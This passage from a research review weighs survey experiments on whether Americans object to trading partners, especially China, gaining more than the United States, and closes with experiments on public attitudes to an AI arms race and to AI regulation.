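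Black respondents also gave somewhat less support to unfavourable terms, and they supported equal and favourable terms to the same degree. These estimates are rough because there were only about 200 Black respondents. More generally, a tariff cut is a concession, but economists would expect many such cuts to benefit the country that makes them, so the terms called unfavourable need not leave America with the smaller gain. The experiment also didn't name the trading partner, so we can't tell from it whether Americans judge China by a different standard.

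Opinion about trade with China has shifted since 2018. The Chicago Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports on two national polls from March and May 2026, each of about 1,000 adults. Support for higher tariffs on Chinese imports had fallen to 38 percent, from 55 percent in the autumn of 2024. Two thirds of Americans thought the existing tariffs had been bad for the US economy, and 72 percent thought they had been bad for China's. Respondents today might therefore find the win-lose vignette hard to believe, because in it limits on Chinese imports make Americans better off.

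In the same polls, 72 percent supported a deal that would lower tariffs on Chinese goods in exchange for larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. Among Republicans, 70 percent supported the deal, though 74 percent of Republicans also favoured higher tariffs on China. Many must hold both views, presumably because the deal included a concrete gain for the United States and the tariff question did not.

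The pollsters did not say which country would gain more from the deal, so their respondents were in much the same position as people in the experiment who did not read the extra sentence. If learning of a larger Chinese gain lowered support for this deal by the same 10.7 points, about 61 percent would still support it. That is a rough guess, because nobody knows whether the effect is the same size now. Since 2021, the share of Americans who call China an adversary has fallen from 29 to 21 percent, while the share who call it a rival has risen from 31 to 37 percent.

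The polls also suggest that the type of trade matters. The Chicago Council found that 69 percent of Americans, including 61 percent of Democrats, want to prohibit US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. American companies would presumably profit from those sales, just as American farmers would profit from selling more soybeans. Many of the people who would welcome more soybean sales must therefore want to ban the high-tech sales.

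## Is the motive rivalry, fairness or favouritism towards one's own country?

Yeung and Quek showed that a trade deal loses support when China gains more than the United States, but either rivalry or a dislike of unequal outcomes could explain this. People who care only about how Americans do would not react to China's gain. To separate these motives, researchers have to hold the American gain constant, vary the partner's gain, and include cases where the United States gains more.

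### What each motive predicts

Grieco's formula with a positive k describes rivalry, because every unit the partner loses makes the deal more attractive. Favouritism, as this section uses the word, means looking only at America's own result. For inequity aversion, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is a person's own gain and y is the other side's. The term max(y − x, 0) is the size of her deficit and max(x − y, 0) is the size of her lead, and each is zero if there isn't one. So α is how much she minds being behind, and β is how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is never negative and that α is at least as large as β, which means that nobody enjoys a lead and everyone minds a deficit at least as much as a lead of the same size.

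Suppose America gains 10 whatever happens to its partner. The table shows what the deal is worth to someone motivated by rivalry (k = 0.5), someone averse to inequity (α = 0.8, β = 0.3) and someone who considers only the American result.

| Partner's result | Rivalry | Inequity aversion | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 20 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Gains 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gains 5 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
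| Loses 10 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

Rivalry and inequity aversion predict the same preferences when the partner gains at least as much as America. They differ only when America is ahead, because a lead makes a rival happier and an inequity-averse person less happy. Grieco's formula is the Fehr-Schmidt formula with α equal to k and β equal to −k, so the sign of β distinguishes a rival from someone who wants equality.

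Even a choice that requires giving up American gains can mislead researchers if they test only one version of it. The inequity-averse person in the table would turn down 10 for America and 20 for China to get 6 each, as a determined rival would. But she would not make the same sacrifice to remove an American lead. If the unequal deal gave America 10 and China nothing, she would value it at 7 and keep it.

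### Jobs at home and jobs abroad

Mutz and Kim ran the experiment that comes closest to keeping the American gain fixed. Their respondents came from a panel that the survey company GfK had recruited by random sampling, so they were more representative than Mechanical Turk workers. In October 2013 the panel answered questions about social dominance orientation and the effects of trade. That December, 2,350 of them read about a trade policy and rated their support for it from 1 to 4.

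The policy either gained jobs for Americans and cost people in a partner country theirs, did the reverse, or created jobs in both countries. The text described the partner only as "a country that we trade with". The numbers also varied, so one respondent might read that 10 foreigners would gain jobs for each American who lost one, and another that 1,000 would.

Favouritism towards Americans was very strong. Average support was 69 percent higher when Americans gained jobs than when they lost them. Only 22 percent favoured a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 jobs abroad. Even respondents who disagreed that America was superior to other countries favoured American workers.

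When Americans gained, average support was about the same whether the partner gained or lost. It was 2.78 in one condition and 2.74 in the other, a difference easily explained by chance. This matches the flat column for favouritism in the table, and Mutz and Kim at first call it benign neglect.

However, the average combined two groups that reacted in opposite ways. People below the median in social dominance orientation liked the policy more when the partner gained too, while people above the median liked it more when the partner lost. *How Much is One American Worth?* (Mutz and Lee, 2020) reports what appears to be the same American data, with matching dates and sample sizes. Based on its statistical tables, the two groups' reactions differed by an estimated half a point on the four-point scale. Since the overall average hardly moved, each group must have shifted by roughly a quarter of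 a point.

There was a similar split over zero-sum beliefs. In October, half of the sample had said that trade helps employment in partner countries and hurts it in the United States. Mutz and Kim write that these people found the policy "far more attractive" when the partner lost jobs. Mutz and Lee write that the same people found the policy that helps both countries only "slightly less desirable". The numbers imply a difference of 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is closer to the second description.

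Rivalry may not explain even this small penalty. These people believed that trade eliminates jobs in America and usually creates them abroad, so they may have doubted the promised American gain more when the policy also created jobs abroad. The result for social dominance orientation is harder to explain this way, because the scale measures attitudes to groups in general and had almost no correlation with zero-sum beliefs.

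Mutz and Kim similarly suggest that, across the whole sample, a deal in which both countries gain makes people feel that America has gained less. But their follow-up question asked which country would benefit more, and by how much. The answers measure the perceived gap between the two countries' gains, so they can't show whether people thought the American gain itself was smaller.

### Canadians give foreign jobs more weight

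Mutz and Lee put the same policies to 2,000 Canadians in May 2016. Canadian support was about half a point higher when the partner gained jobs too, while American support was unchanged. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the average Canadian has a positive β and the average American has a β of around zero.

They also estimated how many foreign jobs people treat as equivalent to one at home, by comparing support for a policy that eliminates one job at home and creates a given number abroad with support for the opposite policy. The two policies became about equally popular among Canadians at 10 foreign jobs, but were still far apart among Americans at 1,000. We shouldn't take these figures as measures of how much people value a foreign job, though, because support never moved by a full point on the four-point scale even when the number of jobs rose a thousandfold. Respondents were probably reacting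 to which country won and paying little attention to how many people were affected.

Mutz and Lee attribute the difference between the countries to attitudes towards competition. Americans view competition more favourably than Canadians do, according to the World Values Survey, and are more likely to see trade as a contest their country is losing (50 percent compared with 27 percent). But the countries differ in many other ways, including how much they depend on trade. The two experiments also took place more than two years apart, with samples that different companies recruited by different methods.

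Comparisons within each country are more informative. Among Americans, extra jobs abroad raised support only among those who had not previously seen trade as zero-sum. Among Canadians, the policy that helped both countries was more popular whether or not they had previously seen trade as zero-sum, and the difference between these two groups of Canadians was not significant at the 5 percent level. Seeing trade as a competition seems to make Americans give less weight to foreign jobs, but it can't be the only reason they give them less weight than Canadians do.

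### Could two motives have cancelled out?

Yeung and Quek object that Mutz and Kim's comparison changes two things at once. When the partner country loses jobs instead of gaining them, the United States gets further ahead, but people there are also harmed. If rivalry raised average support by 0.3 points and reluctance to harm people lowered it by 0.3, average support would be the same as if nobody cared about the partner.

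The wording could easily have provoked such reluctance. In the sample text that Mutz and Lee print, a person who loses a job also "has less money to support their family". Their results for empathy, which they measured as a general personality trait, also support the objection. People high in empathy supported the policy less than others did when the partner lost jobs, but empathy made no difference when both countries gained.

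Both motives were therefore probably present in the sample, and the null result is not good evidence that Americans are indifferent to their partners. It is unclear whether many individuals felt both motives at once, because the results for empathy and social dominance would look much the same if some people wanted the partner to lose and others didn't want anyone to lose.

The two experiments may also conflict less than they seem. Yeung and Quek's respondents reacted to America falling behind, and that reaction depends on α. Mutz and Kim mainly compared a deal that helps both countries with one that puts America far ahead, a comparison that depends on β. If Americans dislike being behind but on average don't care how far ahead they are, that would explain both results without any effects having to cancel out.

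The condition in which both countries gained jobs combined very different ratios. In some versions the partner gained up to 1,000 jobs for each American job, and in others the ratio was reversed. Averaging over them could hide a drop in support when the United States gains far less than its partner. The replication data are public, so comparing support across the ratios would be worthwhile. The average answer to another question also implies that at least a fifth of respondents who read that only Americans would gain did not answer that the United States would benefit more. This misunderstanding would make any real effect of the partner's losses look smaller.

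### Equal and unequal tariff cuts

American presidents usually talk about fairness in trade as a matter of equal treatment. *Fair Play?*, an earlier version of an article Brutger and Rathbun published in 2021, counts 584 presidential references to "fair trade" since 1948. Of the 96 specific enough to classify, 88 were about treatment, such as unequal access to markets. Brutger and Rathbun's two experiments, from late 2017, tested whether the public thinks about fairness the same way.

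The first is the tariff experiment whose data on White and Black respondents Lobo and Brutger later reanalysed. In the full sample of 3,136 respondents, support for an agreement in which both countries cut their tariffs equally was 51 percent. Support was 20 percentage points lower when the United States had to cut more, but within one point of the equal-cuts figure when the other country had to cut more.

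People who wanted America to gain as much as possible, or to gain more than its partner, should have preferred the terms that favoured it. Respondents also rated equal terms as the fairest. Even the agreement most favourable to America, with the United States cutting its tariffs by 30 percent and its partner by 90, scored 0.18 points lower for fairness on a five-point scale than one in which both cut by 90. So respondents were not simply calling whatever helped America fair.

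But respondents were much more alert to unfairness when it disadvantaged America. If the partner cut its tariffs by 30 percent, raising the American cut from 60 to 90 percent lowered the fairness rating by another 0.23 points. Larger American advantages did not make an agreement seem less fair. Brutger and Rathbun call this "myopic fairness", and it corresponds to a large α and a small β.

They estimate that perceived fairness explains about 60 percent of the extra support for favourable over unfavourable agreements. That estimate deserves some caution, because researchers can randomly assign the terms of an agreement but not people's judgment of its fairness. Someone who dislikes an agreement because it seems bad for America may call it unfair for that reason. People also choose standards of fairness that suit them. In an experiment that Brutger and Rathbun describe, typists who had done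 most of the work thought it fairer to divide the pay by work done, while people who had checked a single paragraph thought it fairer to divide it equally.

Brutger and Rathbun conclude that Americans will sacrifice national gains for fairness, but this experiment can't show that. Each respondent rated a single agreement, so nobody chose equal terms over terms that would have been better for America. Respondents supported both kinds of agreement equally, which suggests that they don't insist on an advantage, but not that they would give up national gains to avoid one.

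Whether people who opposed unfavourable terms were making a sacrifice depends on how they thought about tariffs. Economists expect countries to benefit from many of their own tariff cuts, so they would usually see rejecting a larger American cut for the sake of equality as a sacrifice. But a respondent who saw the cut as a concession would think the larger cut left America worse off, and could oppose it without caring what the partner got.

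Respondents probably didn't weigh the gains from trade as an economist would. Support was about the same whether both countries cut their tariffs by 30, 60 or 90 percent, although deeper cuts on both sides should mean larger gains. Favouritism could therefore explain much of the 20-point drop. It is a weaker explanation for why favourable terms were no more popular than equal ones.

### Trade balances and hard work

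The second experiment took place two weeks later with 3,201 respondents from the same panel. About half of them had probably taken part in the tariff experiment too, so it isn't a fully independent check. This time the scenario described an agreement already in force, under which the United States exported twice as much to its partner as it imported, imported twice as much as it exported, or had roughly balanced trade.

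Brutger and Rathbun also varied whether American workers were twice as productive as the partner's, half as productive or equally productive, to test equity separately from equality. Equity means that each side's reward should match its contribution, so a country with more productive workers deserves a larger reward.

Respondents again thought the equal outcome was fairest. Balanced trade scored 0.43 points higher than an American deficit and 0.14 points higher than an American surplus. The share who called the agreement fair was 13 percentage points higher for balanced trade than for a deficit and 7 points higher than for a surplus.

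People applied the idea of equity selectively. They considered an American surplus somewhat fairer if American workers were more productive, but they did not consider an American deficit any fairer if foreign workers were more productive, even though the same principle would justify it. When trade was balanced, productivity did affect their judgments of fairness, and they considered balanced trade between equally productive workers the fairest outcome.

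Respondents did not give up absolute gains for equality here either. They rated the agreement's fairness and their support for renegotiating it, but the text mentioned no American gain to give up. A trade surplus is not the same as a gain, since a country also benefits from its imports. Someone who wants to renegotiate a deal that leaves America with a deficit presumably hopes for better terms, and has not accepted a smaller American gain to get them.

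### Fairness among White and Black Americans

Myopic fairness may be more common among some Americans than others. Lobo and Brutger argue that White Americans, who are used to a privileged position, are especially troubled by falling behind, while Black Americans are more likely to think of fairness as equality. They reanalysed the tariff experiment and found the following average fairness ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

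| Terms of the agreement | White respondents | Black respondents |
|---|---|---|
| United States cuts more | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Equal cuts | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Other country cuts more | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Black respondents considered an agreement just as fair when it favoured the other country as when it favoured the United States. White respondents' fairness ratings differed by 0.58 points between the two cases. The gap between the two groups is about 3.4 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

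The claim that Black respondents preferred equality is less certain. They rated equal terms 0.23 points higher than terms that favoured the other country, but with only about 70 Black respondents per row, that difference could easily be due to chance. They may instead have paid less attention to the terms. Lobo and Brutger also developed their hypothesis after the original results were known and did not preregister an analysis plan, so the finding needs to be tested on a new sample.

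White respondents of all political leanings saw terms that favoured the United States as fairer than terms that favoured its partner. The difference was 0.46 points among liberals and 0.81 among conservatives, and 0.48 among Democrats and 0.69 among Republicans. The gap between liberals and conservatives was statistically significant, but the gap between the parties was not quite significant.

In Mutz and Kim's experiment, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of trade that gained jobs for America and lost them for the partner country, while Democrats were more supportive when both countries gained. Dislike of an American deficit thus seems common in both parties, but Republicans seem more content than Democrats with a partner's loss.

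### Which motive fits best?

Favouritism explains the largest effects. Whether Americans gained or lost jobs mattered far more than what happened to the partner. But favouritism alone doesn't explain why respondents rated Yeung and Quek's deal lower when the partner's gain grew, or why they considered equal tariff cuts fairer than cuts that favoured the United States.

The results best fit a combination of strong favouritism towards one's own country and a dislike of inequality that applies mostly when one's own country is behind. People with these motives would object to a larger foreign gain, be as happy with equal terms as with favourable ones, and on average be indifferent to a partner's losses. Rivalry motivates a smaller group, mainly people high in social dominance orientation.

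This conclusion is better supported for trading partners in general than for China. Neither Mutz and Kim nor Brutger and Rathbun named the other country, and people who want only equal terms with most countries may still want to beat a rival. In Yeung and Quek's experiment, support fell when the other country gained more, but the fall was only about two fifths as large when that country was unnamed as when it was China. If the smaller fall reflects a dislike of being behind that applies equally to every country, the rest of the fall for China could be due to rivalry, distrust of China or chance.

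Some evidence suggests that people can prefer equal outcomes even when relations are hostile. Brutger and Rathbun cite a 2016 study by Gottfried and Trager in which Americans considered a hypothetical territorial dispute with Russia. An even split was slightly more popular than a settlement that favoured the United States. A similar test for trade with China would keep a stated American gain fixed and vary whether China gained more, the same or less. Higher support when China gained less than when both gained equally would be good evidence of rivalry.

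## Does a security threat or a shift in power make Americans less willing to accept unequal gains?

Most of the trade experiments concerned jobs, tariffs and citizens' welfare, which are hard to use against another country. If ordinary Americans worry about what a partner could later do with its larger gain, as states do in Powell's model, they should mind a Chinese gain more when it can pay for weapons.

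Suppose an American cares only about American welfare and is considering the deal worth 10 to the United States and 20 to China. If China will spend its extra 10 on consumer goods, she values the deal at 10. If China will spend it on weapons, and the United States will eventually lose 1.5 units through reduced influence or higher defence spending for each unit of the gap, she values the deal at 10 − 1.5 × 10, or −5. In the second case she answers like someone with a k of 1.5, even though she doesn't dislike unequal gains as such.

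A threat could also lower support without changing k, because people may dislike any deal with an enemy, however fair the terms. These invented numbers show the difference.

| Partner | Support if gains are equal | Support if partner gains more | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Enemy, if only the starting level changes | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Enemy, if sensitivity to the gap also changes | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

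Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only by varying both the threat and the division of gains, then comparing the falls in support. Yeung and Quek's experiment allows this comparison, but the larger fall for China than for Country X could be due to chance.

Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro introduced the label "intuitive neorealists" in 2001 for people who judge trade by its effect on national power. Their trade experiment also varied which country gained more, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Support for trade restrictions was highest when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy, but that alone doesn't show that people mind losing ground more when the partner is an enemy. If losing ground, facing an enemy and facing a rich country each added 10 points to support for restrictions, the scenario with all three would have the most support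 even though people minded losing ground to an enemy no more than to an ally.

### When trade strengthens the partner's military

American politicians have long disagreed about whether trade with China is good or bad for security. In 2000, when Congress was deciding whether to normalise trade with China permanently, Senator Charles Grassley argued that free trade helps keep the peace. Two years later, a commission on security relations with China reported that many experts thought the United States was strengthening a potential challenger.

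In *Public Opinion on Geopolitics and Trade*, Carnegie and Gaikwad (2022) asked 1,208 Americans about trade with either an ally or an adversary. They also randomly varied whether trade would benefit the partner's military, whether it would help peace, and whether the partner was a democracy.

Support was 58 percent for trade with an ally and 39 percent for trade with an adversary. Support fell from 48 to 30 percent when trade would benefit an adversary's military, but only from 60 to 56 percent when it would benefit an ally's, a drop that could easily be chance. The two drops differ by 14 percentage points (standard error 5.6). A difference this large would arise only about one time in a hundred if a military benefit reduced support equally for both kinds of partner.

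This is the best evidence that a threat makes people more sensitive to the other side's gain and doesn't just lower their baseline support for trade. Baseline support also fell, with trade with an adversary 12 points less popular than trade with an ally even when it brought no military benefit.

The result fits Powell's view well. An ally with a stronger army may be useful to the United States, so its military gain is partly an American gain. People who disliked unequal gains for their own sake would have less reason to distinguish allies from adversaries. However, respondents compared a military gain with no military gain, not an equal division with an unequal one. The experiment also can't show whether people mind an adversary's larger economic gain more than an ally's when neither will spend it on weapons.

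The possibility of peace affected support for trade with an adversary even more than the military benefit did. The support levels below come from Carnegie and Gaikwad's published regression results.

| Trade with an adversary | Does not benefit its military | Benefits its military |
|---|---|---|
| Does not help peace | 31% | 15% |
| Helps peace | 65% | 46% |

More people supported trade that helped peace but strengthened the adversary's military (46 percent) than trade that did neither (31 percent). Each figure comes from only about 150 people, but the difference is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. The prospect of peace raised support enough that many people accepted the adversary's military gain, but it didn't make people indifferent to that gain. The gain lowered support by 19 points when trade helped peace and by 16 points when it didn't.

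The respondents averaged about 36 years old, much younger than American adults as a whole, so these percentages shouldn't be read as estimates of national opinion. The treatment effects may apply to the wider population better than the percentages do. Carnegie and Gaikwad also ran experiments in India, where respondents likewise preferred trading with allies.

### Giving up an economic gain to limit a military one

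The same researchers ran a conjoint experiment in which respondents chose between trade agreements that varied at random in six features. Each respondent considered ten agreements. The table shows how much some of the features changed an agreement's chance of being picked.

| Feature of the agreement | Compared with | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's military grows a little | No growth | −3.8 |
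| Partner's military grows a lot | No growth | −16.8 |
| No effect on the US economy | Helps it a little | −10.7 |
| Hurts the US economy a little | Helps it a little | −27.0 |
| Conflict becomes a little less likely | No change | +8.1 |
| Conflict becomes a lot less likely | No change | +18.4 |
| Partner is an adversary | Partner is an ally | −27.4 |

These results come close to testing whether respondents would give up an American gain to limit a partner's. If one agreement helped the US economy a little but let the partner's military grow a lot, and an otherwise identical agreement did neither, the second would be more likely to be chosen. Losing the small economic benefit lowers an agreement's chances by 10.7 points, while a lot of military growth lowers them by 16.8. On average, respondents were willing to forgo a small American gain to avoid a large increase in the partner's military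 strength.

But if the partner's military grew only a little, the agreement that helped the US economy did about 7 points better. An agreement that hurt the US economy a little lost 27 points, so respondents would not accept economic harm even to prevent a lot of military growth. A treaty's opponents may therefore find it easier to persuade Americans to pass up a benefit than to accept a loss.

These numbers don't give a value of k, because "a little" and "a lot" have no common unit. The effects are also averages across allies and adversaries. Judging by the first experiment, military growth probably reduces support for an agreement with an adversary by more than 16.8 points and for an agreement with an ally by less.

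The conjoint experiment described the partner's military as either "much smaller" or "a little smaller" than America's. Respondents preferred the much weaker partner, though by less than 3 points. Lieshout expected states to be most sensitive to gaps when they are close to equal in power, but testing that would require checking whether military growth lowered support more when the partner's military was only a little smaller. The experiment also didn't name any country, so it didn't test how respondents felt about China in particular.

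### When the partner is overtaking America

*Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger 2022) reports parallel experiments conducted in the winter of 2020–21 with about 1,900 Americans and 2,500 Chinese. Respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. Some received no further information. Others read a short text and saw a graph of the two countries' economic output from 2000 to 2030, in which an unnamed partner either overtook their country or fell further behind it. In a final version, the graph showed China overtaking the United States, which meant decline for the American respondents' country and a rise for the Chinese respondents' country.

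Respondents then rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). These are the averages in an October 2022 draft, except for the last Chinese figure, which is calculated from the reported percentage drop.

| Information | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Own country declining, partner unnamed | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China overtaking the United States | 0.1 | About 0.6 |

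The draft reports drops of 43 and 86 percent in American support. These percentages measure the change in the average score, not in the number of people who supported the agreement. In the 86 percent drop, the average fell from 0.7 to 0.1. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, it would have fallen from 3.7 to 3.1, or 16 percent.

An average of 0.1 means that support and opposition were nearly balanced in the group that read about China, not that 86 percent of supporters changed their minds. Across all four American groups, 56 percent of those who gave an opinion supported the agreement and 15 percent opposed it. The researchers left out the 27 percent of Americans who answered "Don't know". Leaving them out could distort the comparison between groups if news of American decline also affected who gave an opinion.

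The drop of 0.6 on a scale four points long is still large. It is proportionally bigger than the 0.71 drop on a six-point scale when Yeung and Quek's respondents learned that China would gain more from trade. But Nguyen and colleagues changed the partner's identity as well as its expected power. Every American group that read about China also read that it would overtake the United States. The 0.3 drop for an unnamed partner can be attributed to news of decline, while the further 0.3 could come from the mention of China.

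Naming China might be enough to explain that further fall. In Yeung and Quek's experiment, naming China lowered the trade deal's rating by 0.49 points, which is about as large a fall relative to the length of the scale.

The Chinese results point the same way. Chinese respondents' support fell by 28 percent of the average score when they read that China would overtake the United States, news they should have welcomed if they cared only about their country's relative power. Support fell less, by 18 percent, when China itself was declining relative to an unnamed country. The researchers suggest that tension with the United States made respondents reluctant to trade with it. Americans may have reacted to China in much the same way.

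News that respondents' own country was pulling ahead did not significantly raise support in either country. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that respondents were already confident of their country's position, and that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Respondents in the tariff experiment also reacted more to a disadvantage than to an advantage.

The journal version of the draft, *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger 2024), also concludes that citizens of a rising power support trade with the other country more than citizens of a declining power do.

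### Is concern about decline a concern about relative gains?

The researchers varied the partner's expected power but didn't tell these respondents which country would gain more from the agreement. Some people may have assumed that a fast-growing partner would gain more, but others may have thought that a growing economy would buy more American exports.

The respondents' expectations make the result harder to interpret. Before rating the agreement, they said whether they expected their country to gain or lose from the international order over the next ten years. Americans given no further information averaged 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, while those who read about American decline averaged below zero. Using causal mediation analysis, the researchers estimated that this pessimism explained 97 percent of the difference in American support between the rising and declining scenarios, and 63 percent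 of the difference in Chinese support.

However, the question was about a country's own gains and losses. Someone who expects America to lose from the international order may oppose a trade agreement because she fears an absolute loss, even if she doesn't care how much the other country gets. The estimate would also be biased if something else, such as general gloominess about the world, made people both pessimistic about their country and hostile to trade.

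The reaction was widespread, so the average is less likely to reflect only a few committed nationalists. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly to decline relative to an unnamed country. When the partner was China, support fell by 0.9 points among Republicans and by significantly less among Democrats. Independents and people without a party reacted much like Republicans.

American support also fell more in places with above-average competition from Chinese imports. There it dropped from 0.82 without further information to 0.3 when an unnamed country was overtaking the United States and to 0.0 when China was. Support still fell substantially elsewhere. Fear of losing jobs to China may therefore explain part of the response, though places with many competing imports also differ in other ways.

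### Conceding to a country that will be stronger later

A rising power may accept an agreement now and demand better terms once it is strong enough to get them. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley tested whether Americans think about this. In the winter of 2013–14, 1,372 people on Mechanical Turk read about a fictional island divided between the United States and another country. The other country proposed to take over a small part of the American territory, and respondents decided whether the United States should accept. Some read that the other country would become slightly more powerful in the future, and others that it would become much more powerful.

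People were more likely to reject the proposal when they expected a large shift in power. Everyone considered the same concession, so they must have been reacting to what the other country might do later. In their written explanations, many said that the United States should use its strength while it still had it, or that the other country would come back with further demands. But others wrote about the money and lives that would be lost in a war, and some wanted alternatives to force, such as diplomacy or selling the island.

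A public commitment removed the effect of the large shift. When respondents expecting a large shift read that both countries would publicly agree to the proposal, they were no more likely to reject it than people who expected a small shift. Many theorists would find this surprising, since a promise that requires no sacrifice should not stop a stronger country from breaking it later. Tingley suggests that people value consistency and expect countries to keep their word.

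It is unclear how far such a promise from China would reassure Americans. In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) presented American think-tank staff and members of the public with a hypothetical undemocratic rising power. They varied whether its foreign aid and investment followed existing international norms and whether its statements expressed satisfaction with the existing order. Following the norms generally reduced the sense of threat more than reassuring statements did. The statements could help considerably, but mainly when the country's conduct matched them. Both groups reacted similarly, which gives some reason to think these results apply to people who advise governments as well as to voters.

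In Tingley's second experiment, a separate group of 1,388 people read that the United States, rather than the other country, had become stronger since the island was divided, and decided whether it should demand more territory. Most said no. Some supported a demand, especially after a large shift in power without a public commitment, but they had also read that many Americans were unhappy with the division, which encouraged that answer. When Tingley removed that sentence in another experiment, support for taking more disappeared. Americans seem much more worried about a rising country exploiting them than keen to exploit others when their own country is rising.

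Under the other country's proposal, the United States would lose territory, and the main benefit of accepting was avoiding a fight, so rejecting it is not quite the same as turning down an unequal gain. Tingley also did not vary how much territory changed hands. The result shows that an expected shift in power makes people less willing to give up territory, but not whether it makes them object more to each additional unit they give up.

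### Arms control and unequal limits

An arms-control agreement would be a more natural test. It limits military power directly, so respondents don't have to guess whether a rival will turn its economic gains into weapons, and researchers could easily vary whether the limits are equal. But no published survey experiment appears to have tested Americans' views of a weapons treaty with unequal limits for the United States and China. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's 2018 work on arms control is instead about how hawkish and dovish presidents win support for agreements.

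The closest evidence on unequal security terms is probably Gottfried and Trager's experiment on a territorial dispute with Russia, which suggests that some Americans want equality even with a military rival. But territory is easier to divide evenly than military power. Two countries with different numbers of weapons can accept the same ceiling, make the same percentage cut or destroy the same number. These rules can leave very different gaps between the countries, and respondents could reasonably disagree about which rule is equal.

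A useful experiment would vary whether the other country is China or a friendlier one, and whether its AI compute limit is the same as the United States' or higher. It would then test whether the higher limit reduces support more when the country is China.

Existing experiments give much stronger evidence that threats and power shifts lower baseline support for agreements than that they make people more sensitive to unequal gains. People like agreements less when the partner is an adversary, when it is China or when it is overtaking their own country. The evidence for greater sensitivity comes mainly from Carnegie and Gaikwad's result about military benefits. That result is good evidence about gains an adversary can use in war, but applying it to every case in which China gains more would go too far.

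Negotiators would need to address the two effects differently. Some people who oppose an agreement because China's military would gain too much might accept it if China got a smaller share of the gains. Better terms would do little to persuade people who don't want any agreement with China. But peace greatly increases support for trade with adversaries, which suggests that a convincing reduction in the risk of war could persuade some of these people.

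## What do Americans choose when the trade-off with China concerns AI?

No one appears to have published an experiment in which some Americans are asked about an AI agreement that gives China larger gains than the United States, and others about the same agreement with equal gains. Researchers have run a few experiments that varied other things, and pollsters have asked many questions about AI and China. The polls show how many people choose each answer, but not how much support an agreement would lose if China gained more from it.

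### An experiment about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reported an early experiment with 2,000 Americans. Everyone first read that analysts saw an AI arms race starting, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on systems for surveillance, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. A control group read nothing else. Three other groups each read a short news article with a different message:

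- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. This article quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- An arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely. This one quoted Elon Musk.
- An arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and humanity should use AI for everyone's good. This one quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Respondents then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even at the risk of worsening the arms race. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The examples of cooperation were joint work between American and Chinese laboratories and common safety standards.

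On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people who wanted to invest were about as likely as others to want to cooperate. If most people had seen the two policies as alternatives, the correlation would have been strongly negative. But the correlation may understate the conflict people felt, because some respondents tend to agree with any statement they read, and nobody had to choose between the two policies.

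Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment, by 27 percent according to Zhang and Dafoe, but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe also concluded that people who read it were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive, but the evidence for this is weak. The report's appendix, *Additional data analysis results*, gives a correlation between agreement with the two policies of −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, the difference is about one standard error.

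Every respondent read that the United States might lose some advantages by cooperating, so the experiment can't show how much this warning reduced support. Respondents also had to guess whether losing "some advantages" meant a slightly smaller lead or no lead, and the statement did not mention what China would gain. Still, they leaned towards cooperation after reading that it might have a downside, and most later questions about American leadership in AI mentioned no downside.

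Few experiments have followed. One researcher ran two small randomised studies of attitudes to international cooperation on AI, with 39 and 40 Americans, and neither found a significant effect. If each study compared two equal groups, it would usually have missed any effect smaller than about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The effect in Yeung and Quek's trade experiment was about half that size, so these studies would probably have missed a similar effect.

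### An experiment about how to regulate AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a much larger conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied at random in three features: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

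Across the seven countries, respondents chose about 56 percent of the proposals that favoured safety and 44 percent of those that favoured innovation, a difference of 12 percentage points. Their preference for international over national regulation was about a quarter as large.

Americans also preferred safety to innovation, more strongly than people in most of the other countries did. But they had no clear preference between national and international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg note that the United States and China are the two dominant AI powers, and suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position.

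The experiment can't test that explanation, because none of the three features described what other countries would gain. The proposals also didn't specify which countries would take part, so one American may have pictured shared rules with Britain and Japan, and another a treaty with China. The average could also be near indifference because some people strongly want international rules and others strongly oppose them.

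In the pooled data from all seven countries, the preference for international regulation was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in the workplace or in policing. This is a little surprising if people worry most about relative gains that have military uses. Perhaps they see little point in restricting their own country's weapons if other countries are free to build them. Because the data are pooled, the pattern may not hold for Americans.

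### How important is it to lead?

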